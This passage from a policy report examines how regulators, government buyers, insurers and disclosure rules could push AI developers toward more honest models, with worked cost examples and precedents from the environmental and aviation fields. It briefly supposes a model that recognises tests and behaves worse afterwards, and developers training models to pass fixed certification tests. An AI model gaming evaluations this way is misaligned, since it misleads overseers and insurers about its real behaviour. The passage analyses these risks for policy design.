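Regulators have had more influence through threats and negotiation than through fines. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian ban with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, age checks and a way for people to keep their data out of training within weeks. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. The regulator also took X to court, and X agreed to stop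 using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok.

These cases show that a regulator can affect how a company trains its models, at least when the regulator can stop the company from using data it wants. But the cases concerned privacy, and the changes did not make any of the companies' models more honest.

### Certifying models and judging complaints

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, which would require developers to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Some institutions would certify models before release, and others would judge complaints about them afterwards.

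A certifier could ask a model several thousand questions, compare the answers with reliable sources and refuse a certificate if too many were negligent falsehoods. An adjudicator would start from a single reported statement. If a chatbot had cited an invented court case, the adjudicator would first search the court's records. It could then ask several current models, or the same model in a new conversation, whether the case existed. If nearly all the answers expressed doubt, the developer could feasibly have prevented the error. If the answers were all yes, perhaps because a law journal had printed the false citation, the developer would probably not be at fault.

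This standard becomes stricter as AI improves, without a new law. Because it uses the word "feasibly", an adjudicator could also ask what the industry was able to do. In *Walters*, the judge compared OpenAI's efforts with what the industry did, a test that a company could pass even if the whole industry was careless.

A chatbot can make too many false statements for a tribunal to hear each case. If it gives 100 million answers a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a negligent falsehood, it produces 10,000 of them daily. An adjudicator would have to use complaints to find patterns, test the chatbot on a sample of similar questions and base the penalty on the rate of negligent falsehoods. A penalty that rises with that rate would also give the developer a reason to fix the general fault, whereas a fine for each proven complaint would mostly encourage it to block the statements people had complained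 about.

A developer can train a model to pass a certification test, especially if the questions stay the same. Complaints come from ordinary use, which is harder to train for, but users complain only about errors they notice. A regulator that used both could base some questions in the next test on recent complaints.

Neither institution would automatically favour fixing the model itself over filtering its output, because a filter that removes invented cases also prevents negligent falsehoods. The certifier, like an auditor, would have to test the model with the filter off.

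### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) ask whether developers already have such a duty in Europe. They are concerned with "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do little damage, but they expect the errors to build up over time and degrade science, education and shared knowledge.

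They examine European human rights law and EU rules on AI, online platforms and product liability, and find that duties to tell the truth are limited and apply only in particular sectors. They propose a broader duty for companies that provide language models, based partly on existing duties in science, education, archives and libraries. They also draw on a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Their proposal would require companies to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

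A general duty enforced by a regulator would address harms that private lawsuits miss. If a chatbot gives a million students a slightly wrong account of a historical event, no student has lost enough to sue, but the regulator could act on the combined effect. Evans and colleagues' standard could cover the same errors, but it applies to statements, while Wachter and colleagues focus more on how a company decides what its model should treat as true.

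A company can hold public consultations, publish minutes and still release a model that invents references. The duty would therefore also need a measurable result, such as a maximum rate of false references on a test the company hasn't seen.

### Who decides what is true?

Both proposals require somebody to judge whether a statement is false, which is routine for many statements. A court registry shows whether a case exists, an election office publishes its registration deadlines, and a medicine's approved label gives the maximum dose. Courts already decide what is true in defamation and fraud cases, and the FTC did so when it compared Workado's claim of 98% with the test result.

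Other questions have no such record. Economists disagree about how much a minimum wage affects employment, and historians disagree about why wars began. Even official answers can be wrong. In early 2020, US health officials told the public not to wear masks against COVID-19, then reversed the advice in April. A regulator that marked chatbots against official guidance that March would have penalised a model for correctly recommending masks.

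A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by penalizing only statements that a public record or a repeatable measurement can settle. On disputed questions, it could check only whether the model accurately reports who holds which view. This would leave out many misleading answers, including most flattery, but would cover invented cases, false criminal records and wrong voting deadlines. The attorneys general's phrase "likely to mislead" would be a poor basis for a fine, because two reasonable officials could disagree about whether it applies to the same answer.

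### Could a government abuse the power?

Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger is greater than with ordinary media regulation because a few models answer questions for a great many people. An official who could change how those models describe an election or a war would influence all those users at once, and few of them would notice.

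Governments can easily combine demands for accuracy with political ones, as China's 2023 rules for generative AI do. The rules require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, and also to uphold "core socialist values". A provider that wants to keep operating has to do both, even if they conflict. In the United States, the federal government already sets truthfulness conditions for the models it buys, which gives officials some say over what counts as truthful.

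Leaving the matter to developers has a similar risk, since a few companies decide what their models treat as true. But users can switch to a competitor if one company's model starts producing propaganda, while a legal standard applies to every company in the country.

Several limits would make it harder for a government to abuse these powers. The law could let a regulator penalise a high rate of false answers across thousands of questions, but not order a company to change a particular answer. One body could write the questions and another impose the fines, so that no official controlled both. The question writers could publish each set after using it, with the source for every answer, and developers could challenge an answer in court. A government that wanted models to repeat its account of a disputed election would then have to put that account in an answer key that journalists, rival parties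 and judges could read.

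## Can buyers and insurers make honesty pay?

A customer can refuse to buy a dishonest model, whereas a regulator needs a law before it can demand a more honest one. A large customer can also test the model first and write a maximum error rate into the contract. Similarly, insurers can charge more to cover a model that makes expensive mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that buyers or insurers have changed how developers train their models. US agencies can approve a model based on documents alone, companies mostly seem to choose models for reasons other than honesty, and many insurers are moving to exclude AI losses rather than price them.

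### What a large buyer can do

Someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions can't measure its error rate. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will make about one error, and a model that is wrong 4% of the time will make about two, a difference that could easily be luck. A hospital group that asks 1,000 questions will see about 20 errors from the first model and 40 from the second, which is very unlikely to be luck. The group can also keep its questions secret and pay pharmacists to mark the answers.

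Suppose the group pays $5 million a year and, under its contract, gets back 10% of the fee, or $500,000, for each percentage point of wrong answers above an agreed limit. That adds $500,000 to P in the decision rule given earlier. The fix in that example cost $9 million more than a surface mitigation and removed six percentage points of detected faults, so it pays for itself once P exceeds $1.5 million. Four such customers would give the developer a financial reason to make the fix. The contract would also need to require a minimum share of correct answers, or the developer could stay under the limit by blocking hard questions.

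But the hospital is paying for a working system, and has no particular reason to care whether the vendor fixed the model itself or added a filter that brings errors below the limit. Contracts give vendors a reason to fix the model mainly when the questions are so varied, and change so often, that no filter can keep up. Buyers also have little reason to demand honesty that benefits somebody else, such as a customer whose refund the company would rather not pay.

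### The US government's "truth-seeking" rules

The US government has gone furthest in writing honesty into its contracts. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The first principle is close to this report's definition of honesty, while the second concerns political slant.

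The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

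An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, what instructions the system prompt contains about uncertain questions, and which outputs the filters block. It can also ask for scores on tests of honesty or accuracy. This information would help the agency tell an underlying fix from a surface mitigation, but asking for it is optional.

The agency then decides whether the model complies. The guidance doesn't require the agency to test the model or set a maximum error rate, so a developer can qualify with an unchanged model and documents it has already published. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

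Some agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs the department's buyers to set minimum accuracy thresholds and requires accuracy testing before a system goes into use. If a system repeatedly gives inaccurate or misleading answers, the vendor must correct the problem at its own expense. The correction can include "configuration changes, additional training or tuning, and updated documentation". Only the training would fix the underlying problem, and a vendor will presumably offer the cheapest correction the department will accept.

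The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use, made its own clause mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run automated tests of truthfulness and suspend the model at any time. If a change to the model makes its answers materially less truthful, the vendor must tell the government within seven days.

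| | What the vendor must do | Who tests the model? | Could an unchanged model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Supply the four items | Agencies don't have to | Yes, if the documents satisfy the agency |
| Energy Department rules, May 2026 | Meet an accuracy threshold and correct repeated errors | Testing is compulsory, but the rules don't name a tester | Yes, if it meets the threshold |
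| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make reasonable efforts and report any decline in truthfulness | The government may | Yes, unless the government tests it and objects |

Zava (2026) says in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that GSA would test the system as users receive it. These tests would show how often federal employees get false answers but couldn't separate the model's tendencies from the effect of its filters.

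The financial threat is also modest. If GSA ends an order because the vendor broke the contract, the vendor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the model. On a $2 million order, that is at most $500,000, plus the lost business. A developer with hundreds of federal orders has more to lose, especially if one agency's finding leads others to cancel.

The Pentagon issued its own templates in October. They tell vendors which documents to provide as proof of compliance, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Nobody has shown that any of these rules has changed how a developer trains a model.

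### Should the government define truth when it buys?

The executive order argues that the federal government should hesitate to regulate private AI but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and a pope. Those were errors by almost any standard, and a government that relies on AI for research or public information has good reason to avoid them. A purchasing rule also leaves developers free to sell the same model to other customers.

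EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in opposing GSA's June draft. They objected that it didn't explain how to measure terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity", and that it let the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks. An administration could use that discretion to press developers to change their models' answers on political subjects, and a vendor that refused could lose its contract and have to pay removal costs.

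GSA tightened the clause between drafts, then weakened it before adopting it. The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance and the June draft required them to ensure it, according to Jenner's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts and drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that this phrase could mean "very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left some room for political abuse, but less than before.

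Both sides have a point, and the rules would be better if they separated the two principles. An agency can check many factual answers against public records, but it can't measure neutrality that way. Combining the two principles makes it easy for a developer to dismiss a justified complaint about false answers as political, and for an official to present a political complaint as one about accuracy.

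Many agencies also buy models through resellers or software companies that can't retrain them. The budget office accepts in its guidance that what these vendors can change depends on the developer's cooperation. Jenner notes that some developers may not know their model is used in a federal contract. Without the developer's help, a reseller can still add a filter or a warning, so pressure on it is likely to produce surface fixes that leave the model unchanged.

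### Do private companies choose more honest models?

Private buyers have fewer political reasons to interfere with a model's answers, but there is little evidence that they choose models by hallucination rate. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Companies mostly moved to the best-performing models rather than the cheapest, but the survey didn't separate honesty from other kinds of performance. The survey is also old by the standards of this market, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which the survey found to be the market leader.

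Sellers seem to believe that business customers care. Pieces Technologies presumably advertised such a low hallucination rate to hospitals because it expected the figure to help sales. But buyers who rely on a seller's own figure reward the boldest claim, which may not come from the most honest model.

A better study would follow companies' spending after a published hallucination rate changes sharply, as Google's did in 2026. If Google gained customers in law and medicine, where false answers are expensive, but not in advertising, the lower rate would be a plausible reason. If it gained customers in every field, the new model could just be better or cheaper. No published study has tracked price or market share in this way.

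Buyers could make such choices more easily if their contracts gave them time to test. Zava recommends that private companies copy parts of GSA's clause. The clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to give customers access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days after a major update, or 15 days after a minor one. A law firm could test both models on its own questions during that time and reject the new one if it invented more cases. This is one blogger's advice and doesn't show what companies do, and it works only if the buyer has already written test questions.

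### Insurers are excluding AI

Most companies don't test models, but many buy insurance, and their insurers could do the testing for them. The lawsuits described earlier create demand for this insurance. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that for years ordinary business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

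*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusions. The broadest removes cover for generative AI from a company's general liability policy, including cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes defamation. The second removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by products. Either of the first two could leave a company without cover if its chatbot falsely accused a competitor of fraud. A wrong answer that only costs a customer money usually falls under professional liability insurance instead, but *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading there too.

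Exclusions could in theory encourage honesty, since a company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose a careful model, but only if the company knows it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally says that many don't (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it benefits from concern about this gap. A think-tank report in September also warned brokers not to assume that AI was covered (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

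An exclusion also applies equally to every model, so a company that switches to a model that hallucinates half as often still has no cover and gets no discount. Insurance can reward honesty only if someone sells cover at a price that depends on how honest the model is.

### Policies that cover hallucinations

A few insurers sell such cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI errors, including chatbots' false answers. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy pays if the model later performs worse than expected. For example, it can cover the losses that result if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This gives Armilla a reason to measure accuracy carefully, but the policy doesn't necessarily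 protect a company against errors the model was already making when the cover began.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, links insurance to certification. It publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and companies that meet it can use their test results to get insurance. The standard requires safeguards against hallucinated answers and regular testing by outsiders. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its agents on this basis in early 2026.

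This arrangement may reduce the conflict of interest between auditors and their clients. An ordinary auditor who approves a bad model keeps the fee, while an insurer that approves one has to pay the resulting claims. The benefit depends on the certifier bearing a meaningful share of those losses. AIUC profits from selling certificates and insurance, so it is not a neutral source on their benefits. There are no public claims figures to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

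This kind of certification covers an agent as a company sells it, including safeguards such as a filter that checks answers against source documents. A deployer could therefore earn a certificate without any change to the underlying model.

### When would a discount pay for a fix?

Suppose a developer promises to compensate business customers for losses from hallucinations and buys insurance against those claims. It can expect $20 million of claims a year after a surface mitigation, or $8 million after an underlying fix that costs $9 million more. The insurer adds 25% for its own costs and profit, so premiums that fully reflected the risk would be $25 million with the mitigation and $10 million with the fix.

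The insurer can't be sure the fix worked, so it bases only part of the premium on this developer's results and the rest on the average for the industry. If w is the weight it gives to the developer's own results, between 0 and 1, then

yearly discount = w × ($25 million − $10 million) = w × $15 million

The discount repays the fix within a year if w is above 9/15, or 0.6. All these figures are invented.

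| Insurance | Developer's yearly saving from the fix | Time to repay $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| None; the developer pays all claims | $12 million | 9 months |
| Full cover, premium fully reflects the fix (w = 1) | $15 million | about 7 months |
| Full cover, premium partly reflects the fix (w = 0.2) | $3 million | 3 years |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone (w = 0) | $0 | Never |

Without insurance, a developer has a good reason to fix a dishonest model. Insurance at the same price for everyone removes that reason because the insurer pays for the model's mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Badly priced insurance can therefore cancel out the pressure lawsuits create.

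Insurers usually limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In the third case, if the developer pays a quarter of every claim, the fix saves it $3 million a year on its own share and $2.25 million on the premium, so it recovers the cost in under two years.

A higher w requires better evidence, and insurers have little of it. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. Those companies are the most likely to want cover for a chatbot's wrong answers. Models also change every few months, so insurers may learn little about this year's model from last year's claims. An insurer could require a moderately thorough audit instead, which this developer could afford but a small company with one chatbot could not.

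Even a well-informed insurer cares only about losses that lead to claims. If a chatbot's flattery leads a million people to make slightly worse decisions and nobody sues, it won't raise the developer's premium.

### Many losses at once

Insurers also worry that a single fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that lets an entire production run of defective goods through before anyone notices.

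An insurer might cover 1,000 law firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million and almost never more than $20 million. If every firm uses the same model and an update makes it invent court cases, they could all claim at once. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion also costs $10 million on average, but the insurer must be able to pay the full $1 billion. It will charge more for that risk, cap what it pays, or refuse the business.

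This gives insurers a reason to care about the model itself. Each law firm can check its own citations, but only the insurer's losses depend on how many of its customers use a model with the same fault. The insurer could offer discounts to firms whose supplier tests every update before release, or limit how many of its customers rely on any one model. A large insurer could also ask the developer for training changes that no single firm has the power to demand.

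### Have insurers made other industries safer?

In some industries, insurers have reduced harm by charging riskier customers more. Leaking underground fuel tanks pollute drinking water, and many American states ran funds that covered the clean-up at about the same price for every owner. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, which pushed owners towards private insurers that charged more for old or risky tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. But those insurers could predict leaks well from a tank's age and design, and there is no similarly simple indicator of whether a model is honest.

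*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving for a few months. Drivers became about 30% safer while the device was recording. The study measured this partly by comparing them with their own records after monitoring ended, so much of the improvement was temporary. A model that recognises tests could earn its developer a discount and then behave worse afterwards, so an insurer would do better to sample ordinary use throughout the policy.

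Cyber insurance is the closest comparison and has a mixed record. In the late 2010s, insurers competed for customers with low prices and often relied on short questionnaires about security. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in a 2021 report that cyber insurance had not yet done much to improve security. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, then became so expensive that insurers raised prices steeply. Many also began to refuse customers that lacked basic protections, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. More companies adopted these protections, but the attacks also gave them a reason to do so, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

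Insurers also learned that a questionnaire can't replace an inspection. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication on its systems, but Travelers alleged that only the firewall was protected this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An AI developer that ticks a box saying it has "reduced hallucinations" could mislead an insurer in the same way.

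AI insurers can't simply reuse the security checklist, since Hinton reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. They would need requirements for the model itself, such as a maximum rate of invented citations on secret test questions, measured with filters on and off. Most business policies last a year, so an insurer could lower that maximum at each renewal as models improve.

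## Do penalties discourage developers from looking for faults?

Most of the pressures described so far work only if somebody finds the fault, and the developer is usually best placed to find it. But a plaintiff, a journalist or an insurer may use the developer's test results against it. A developer that expects this may test less, or avoid writing down bad results. Nobody has shown that an AI developer skipped an honesty test for this reason, but companies in other industries have had the same problem, and regulators have tried several remedies.

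*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors brewery in Colorado found, during a costly review of its own operations, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't looked.

### Why ignorance can be cheaper

An internal investigation leaves documents that a court can demand and employees who may talk. Pfaff and Sanchirico show mathematically that, as a result, an ordinary fine can't give a company the right incentives both to investigate and to repair. A fine that is the right size for a company with incriminating files is too low for a company without them, because regulators are less likely to catch the second company.

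Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot has a serious honesty fault. Testing for the fault costs $1 million and repairing it costs $9 million. If somebody proves the fault, the developer owes $100 million, half for harm done before the test and half for harm done after it. The chance of proof is 15% if the developer never tested and 30% if its files contain the test results.

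| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 0.5 × 15% × $100 million = $7.5 million |
| Tests and leaves any fault in place | $1 million + 0.5 × 30% × $100 million = $16 million |
| Tests and repairs, but still owes for past harm | $1 million + 0.5 × ($9 million + 30% × $50 million) = $13 million |
| Tests and repairs, and the regulator waives the penalty for past harm | $1 million + 0.5 × $9 million = $5.5 million |
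| Tests, reports and leaves any fault in place, with immunity for every reported fault | $1 million |

Without protection from penalties, a developer that knows about the fault does best by repairing it, but it would do even better if it never found out. Waiving the penalty for past harm makes testing and repair cost less than not knowing. Immunity for every reported fault is too broad, because the developer then saves another $4.5 million by leaving the fault in place.

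A regulator could also double the penalty for developers that never tested. Skipping the tests would then cost a developer $15 million, more than the $13 million it would cost to test and repair without any waiver.

A company can also avoid uncomfortable facts while meeting every formal requirement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found this "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI developer could similarly run every compulsory test but skip optional ones that it expected to go badly.

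### Confidential reports in aviation

Since the 1970s, US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, without the usual punishment. The reports go to NASA, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes as a third party. Unlike the FAA, NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences.

According to an FAA circular quoted in the aviation magazine Rotor & Wing International, the regulator may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but won't impose a fine or suspension. NASA says this protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within 10 days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

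A later scheme for airline and repair staff, which the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* dates to 1997, resolves reports through corrective action instead of discipline. Airlines that find violations through their own audits can also disclose them to the FAA in return for more lenient treatment.

These programmes have collected many reports, but there is little evidence of how much safer they made flying. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 government review which found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the original scheme, almost 30 years after it began. Airline crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved.

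Aviation is a better precedent for reports by AI companies' employees than for tests by the companies themselves. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another plane, but a developer may not know that its model flatters people until it pays for a test.

### Lower fines for polluters that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a closer equivalent. Its fines have one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Under a policy dating from 1995, the agency waives the first part if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and prevents it from happening again. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the agency reduces the first part by 75%.

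The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. The 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't gain time by keeping its managers uninformed.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that 91.5% of the disclosed violations were failures to report or keep records, compared with 17% in the agency's ordinary enforcement. The average proposed fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's ordinary administrative cases.

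The design of the discount may explain this. Suppose the total fine is F, the agency waives a share x of it for disclosure, and the chance of detection without disclosure is p. Disclosure costs less when

(1 − x) × F < p × F, or p > 1 − x

The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The agency waived $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine, so disclosure made financial sense if the chance of being caught otherwise was above about 2%. If most of a fine recovers what the company saved by polluting, the share waived is much smaller and the company has little reason to confess.

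The same rule applied to AI would probably lead few developers to report sycophancy that makes them money. If sycophancy raised a developer's revenue by $50 million and the regulator took all of it back, waiving the remaining $5 million of the penalty would give the developer little reason to report the problem. Hallucination brings in less extra revenue, so a reduced penalty might do more to encourage developers to report it.

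Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations too. Companies may disclose minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. They may also fear private lawsuits, since the agency can waive its own fine but not a neighbour's claim for damages. An AI developer would have a similar worry about confessing a fault to a regulator.

### Did pollution fall?

*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* follows about 9,500 American facilities that handled hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001. It estimates how different policies changed the chance that inspectors would detect a violation at a typical facility in a given year.

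| Policies in force | Chance of a detected violation |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| The federal discount for disclosure | 18% |
| The federal discount, plus a state law that keeps audit documents confidential | 15% |
| Both of these, plus state immunity for disclosed violations | 16% |
| All three, plus a state self-disclosure policy | 12% |

Keeping audit documents confidential was associated with fewer violations, while adding immunity was not. This mildly supports keeping the documents confidential without granting immunity for violations. The one-point rise associated with immunity is too uncertain to rely on, and the effect of the federal policy was not statistically significant in most regions. States also chose their own laws, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

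*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that companies that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier analysis, facilities that had disclosed a violation later had about 20% fewer accidental toxic releases than similar facilities that hadn't. The improvement came from facilities with clean records. Those with recent violations showed no clear improvement after disclosing, so an AI regulator shouldn't treat one frank report from a repeat offender as proof of reform.

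Studies disagree about whether fear of inspections leads companies to disclose violations. Toffel and Short (2007) review studies that found companies were most likely to disclose violations when they expected to be caught. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, which compares 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that had violations but didn't use the policy, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. In the formula above, a discount works only if the company believes p is high enough, so a regulator that never inspects can't expect serious confessions.

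### What AI developers must report

Reporting laws for AI cover only severe incidents. California requires frontier developers to report these to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

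An invented drug dose that killed a patient could qualify in the EU, but probably not in California. Ordinary flattery and made-up court cases would almost never qualify in either place.

The public won't normally see these reports. California will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. This spares a developer some bad publicity, but it doesn't reduce any penalty. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a developer's lawyers, but it doesn't give the developer immunity.

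California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report. But the state exempts deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it, so a developer can run a hard honesty test without having to report the deception it finds. The exemption also keeps the public and the state from learning about some faults.

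### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Outside researchers have a different reason not to look for faults. A developer may suspend their accounts or sue them if their tests break its terms of service. Someone studying whether a chatbot will deceive customers, for example, may have to send it hundreds of prompts that look like attempts at fraud.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers, or close their accounts, for good-faith research in the public interest that follows established rules for disclosing security flaws. The proposal's most important condition is that companies shouldn't be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

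Brundage and colleagues support similar protection for auditors, who may have far less money than the developers they examine. An auditor might otherwise avoid the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue over a damaging report. The protection would cover only people who follow responsible disclosure practices and don't misuse sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have covered. Developers could offer most of this protection in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

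These safe harbours protect the person who finds a fault and leave the developer's liability unchanged. They therefore don't weaken the pressure to repair a model, but they also don't encourage the developer to run its own tests.

### Has candour hurt AI developers?

No published study has compared news coverage of developers that report bad honesty results with coverage of rivals that stay silent. California's use of OpenAI's admissions in its lawsuit, and the critical stories about Claude's false murder tip, suggest that disclosing faults can hurt a developer. But silence is risky too, since the press reported Gemini's break-ins despite Google's delay in disclosing them. These incidents differed in seriousness, so they can't show which approach harms developers less.

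Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that companies can benefit from disclosing risks. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) studied American chemical companies after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Companies that had published more about their environmental risks before the leak lost less of their stock market value. Investors may have taken fuller disclosure as a sign of better preparation, but it is unclear whether they would judge an AI developer's published hallucination rates the same way.

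Kierans and colleagues argue that careful records can also reduce a developer's liability by showing that it acted responsibly. Not knowing about a fault is not always a defence. They cite a 1932 case in which an American court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could use the same reasoning against a developer that skipped a $1 million honesty test. But this encourages developers to look for faults only if courts apply it, and the judge in *Walters* was satisfied with OpenAI's "industry-leading" efforts.

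### Protecting the report but not the failure to repair

Critics worry that immunity removes the reason to prevent faults. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Dana (1996), who made this argument against immunity for polluters and preferred higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. In December 2025, the EPA told its staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement, according to Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*. According to Crowell's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*, some analysts expect less accountability as a result.

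A regulator can encourage tests without giving up the pressure to repair. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Developer tests and repairs | Developer tests and does nothing | Developer never tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalties | Pays for past harm | Pays in full, and its records help prove the case | Pays in full, but only if outsiders find the fault |
| Immunity for every reported fault | Pays nothing | Pays nothing if it reports | Same as above |
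| Confidential test records | Pays for past harm, if others can prove it | Pays in full, if others can prove it | Same as above |
| Discount for prompt repair | Gives back only what it gained from the fault | Pays in full | Same as above |
| Higher penalty for not testing | Pays for past harm | Pays in full | Pays extra if outsiders find the fault |

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a version of the last design in which the fine depends on how the regulator found the violation. In their example, regulators catch 30% of companies that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. They find revealing documents in 70% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's. A fine of 1⅓ times the harm when there are documents, and eight times when there are none, makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both groups. (The article prints "one-third", but its own figures require 1⅓.)

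That scheme works in theory, but it would be hard to defend after a scandal, because a developer whose files proved that it had known about a dangerous fault would pay a sixth of what an ignorant rival paid. Pfaff and Sanchirico's alternative adds a fine only for faults that the company would have repaired if it had looked. This punishes avoidable ignorance without rewarding inaction, although the regulator has to estimate what a repair would have cost.

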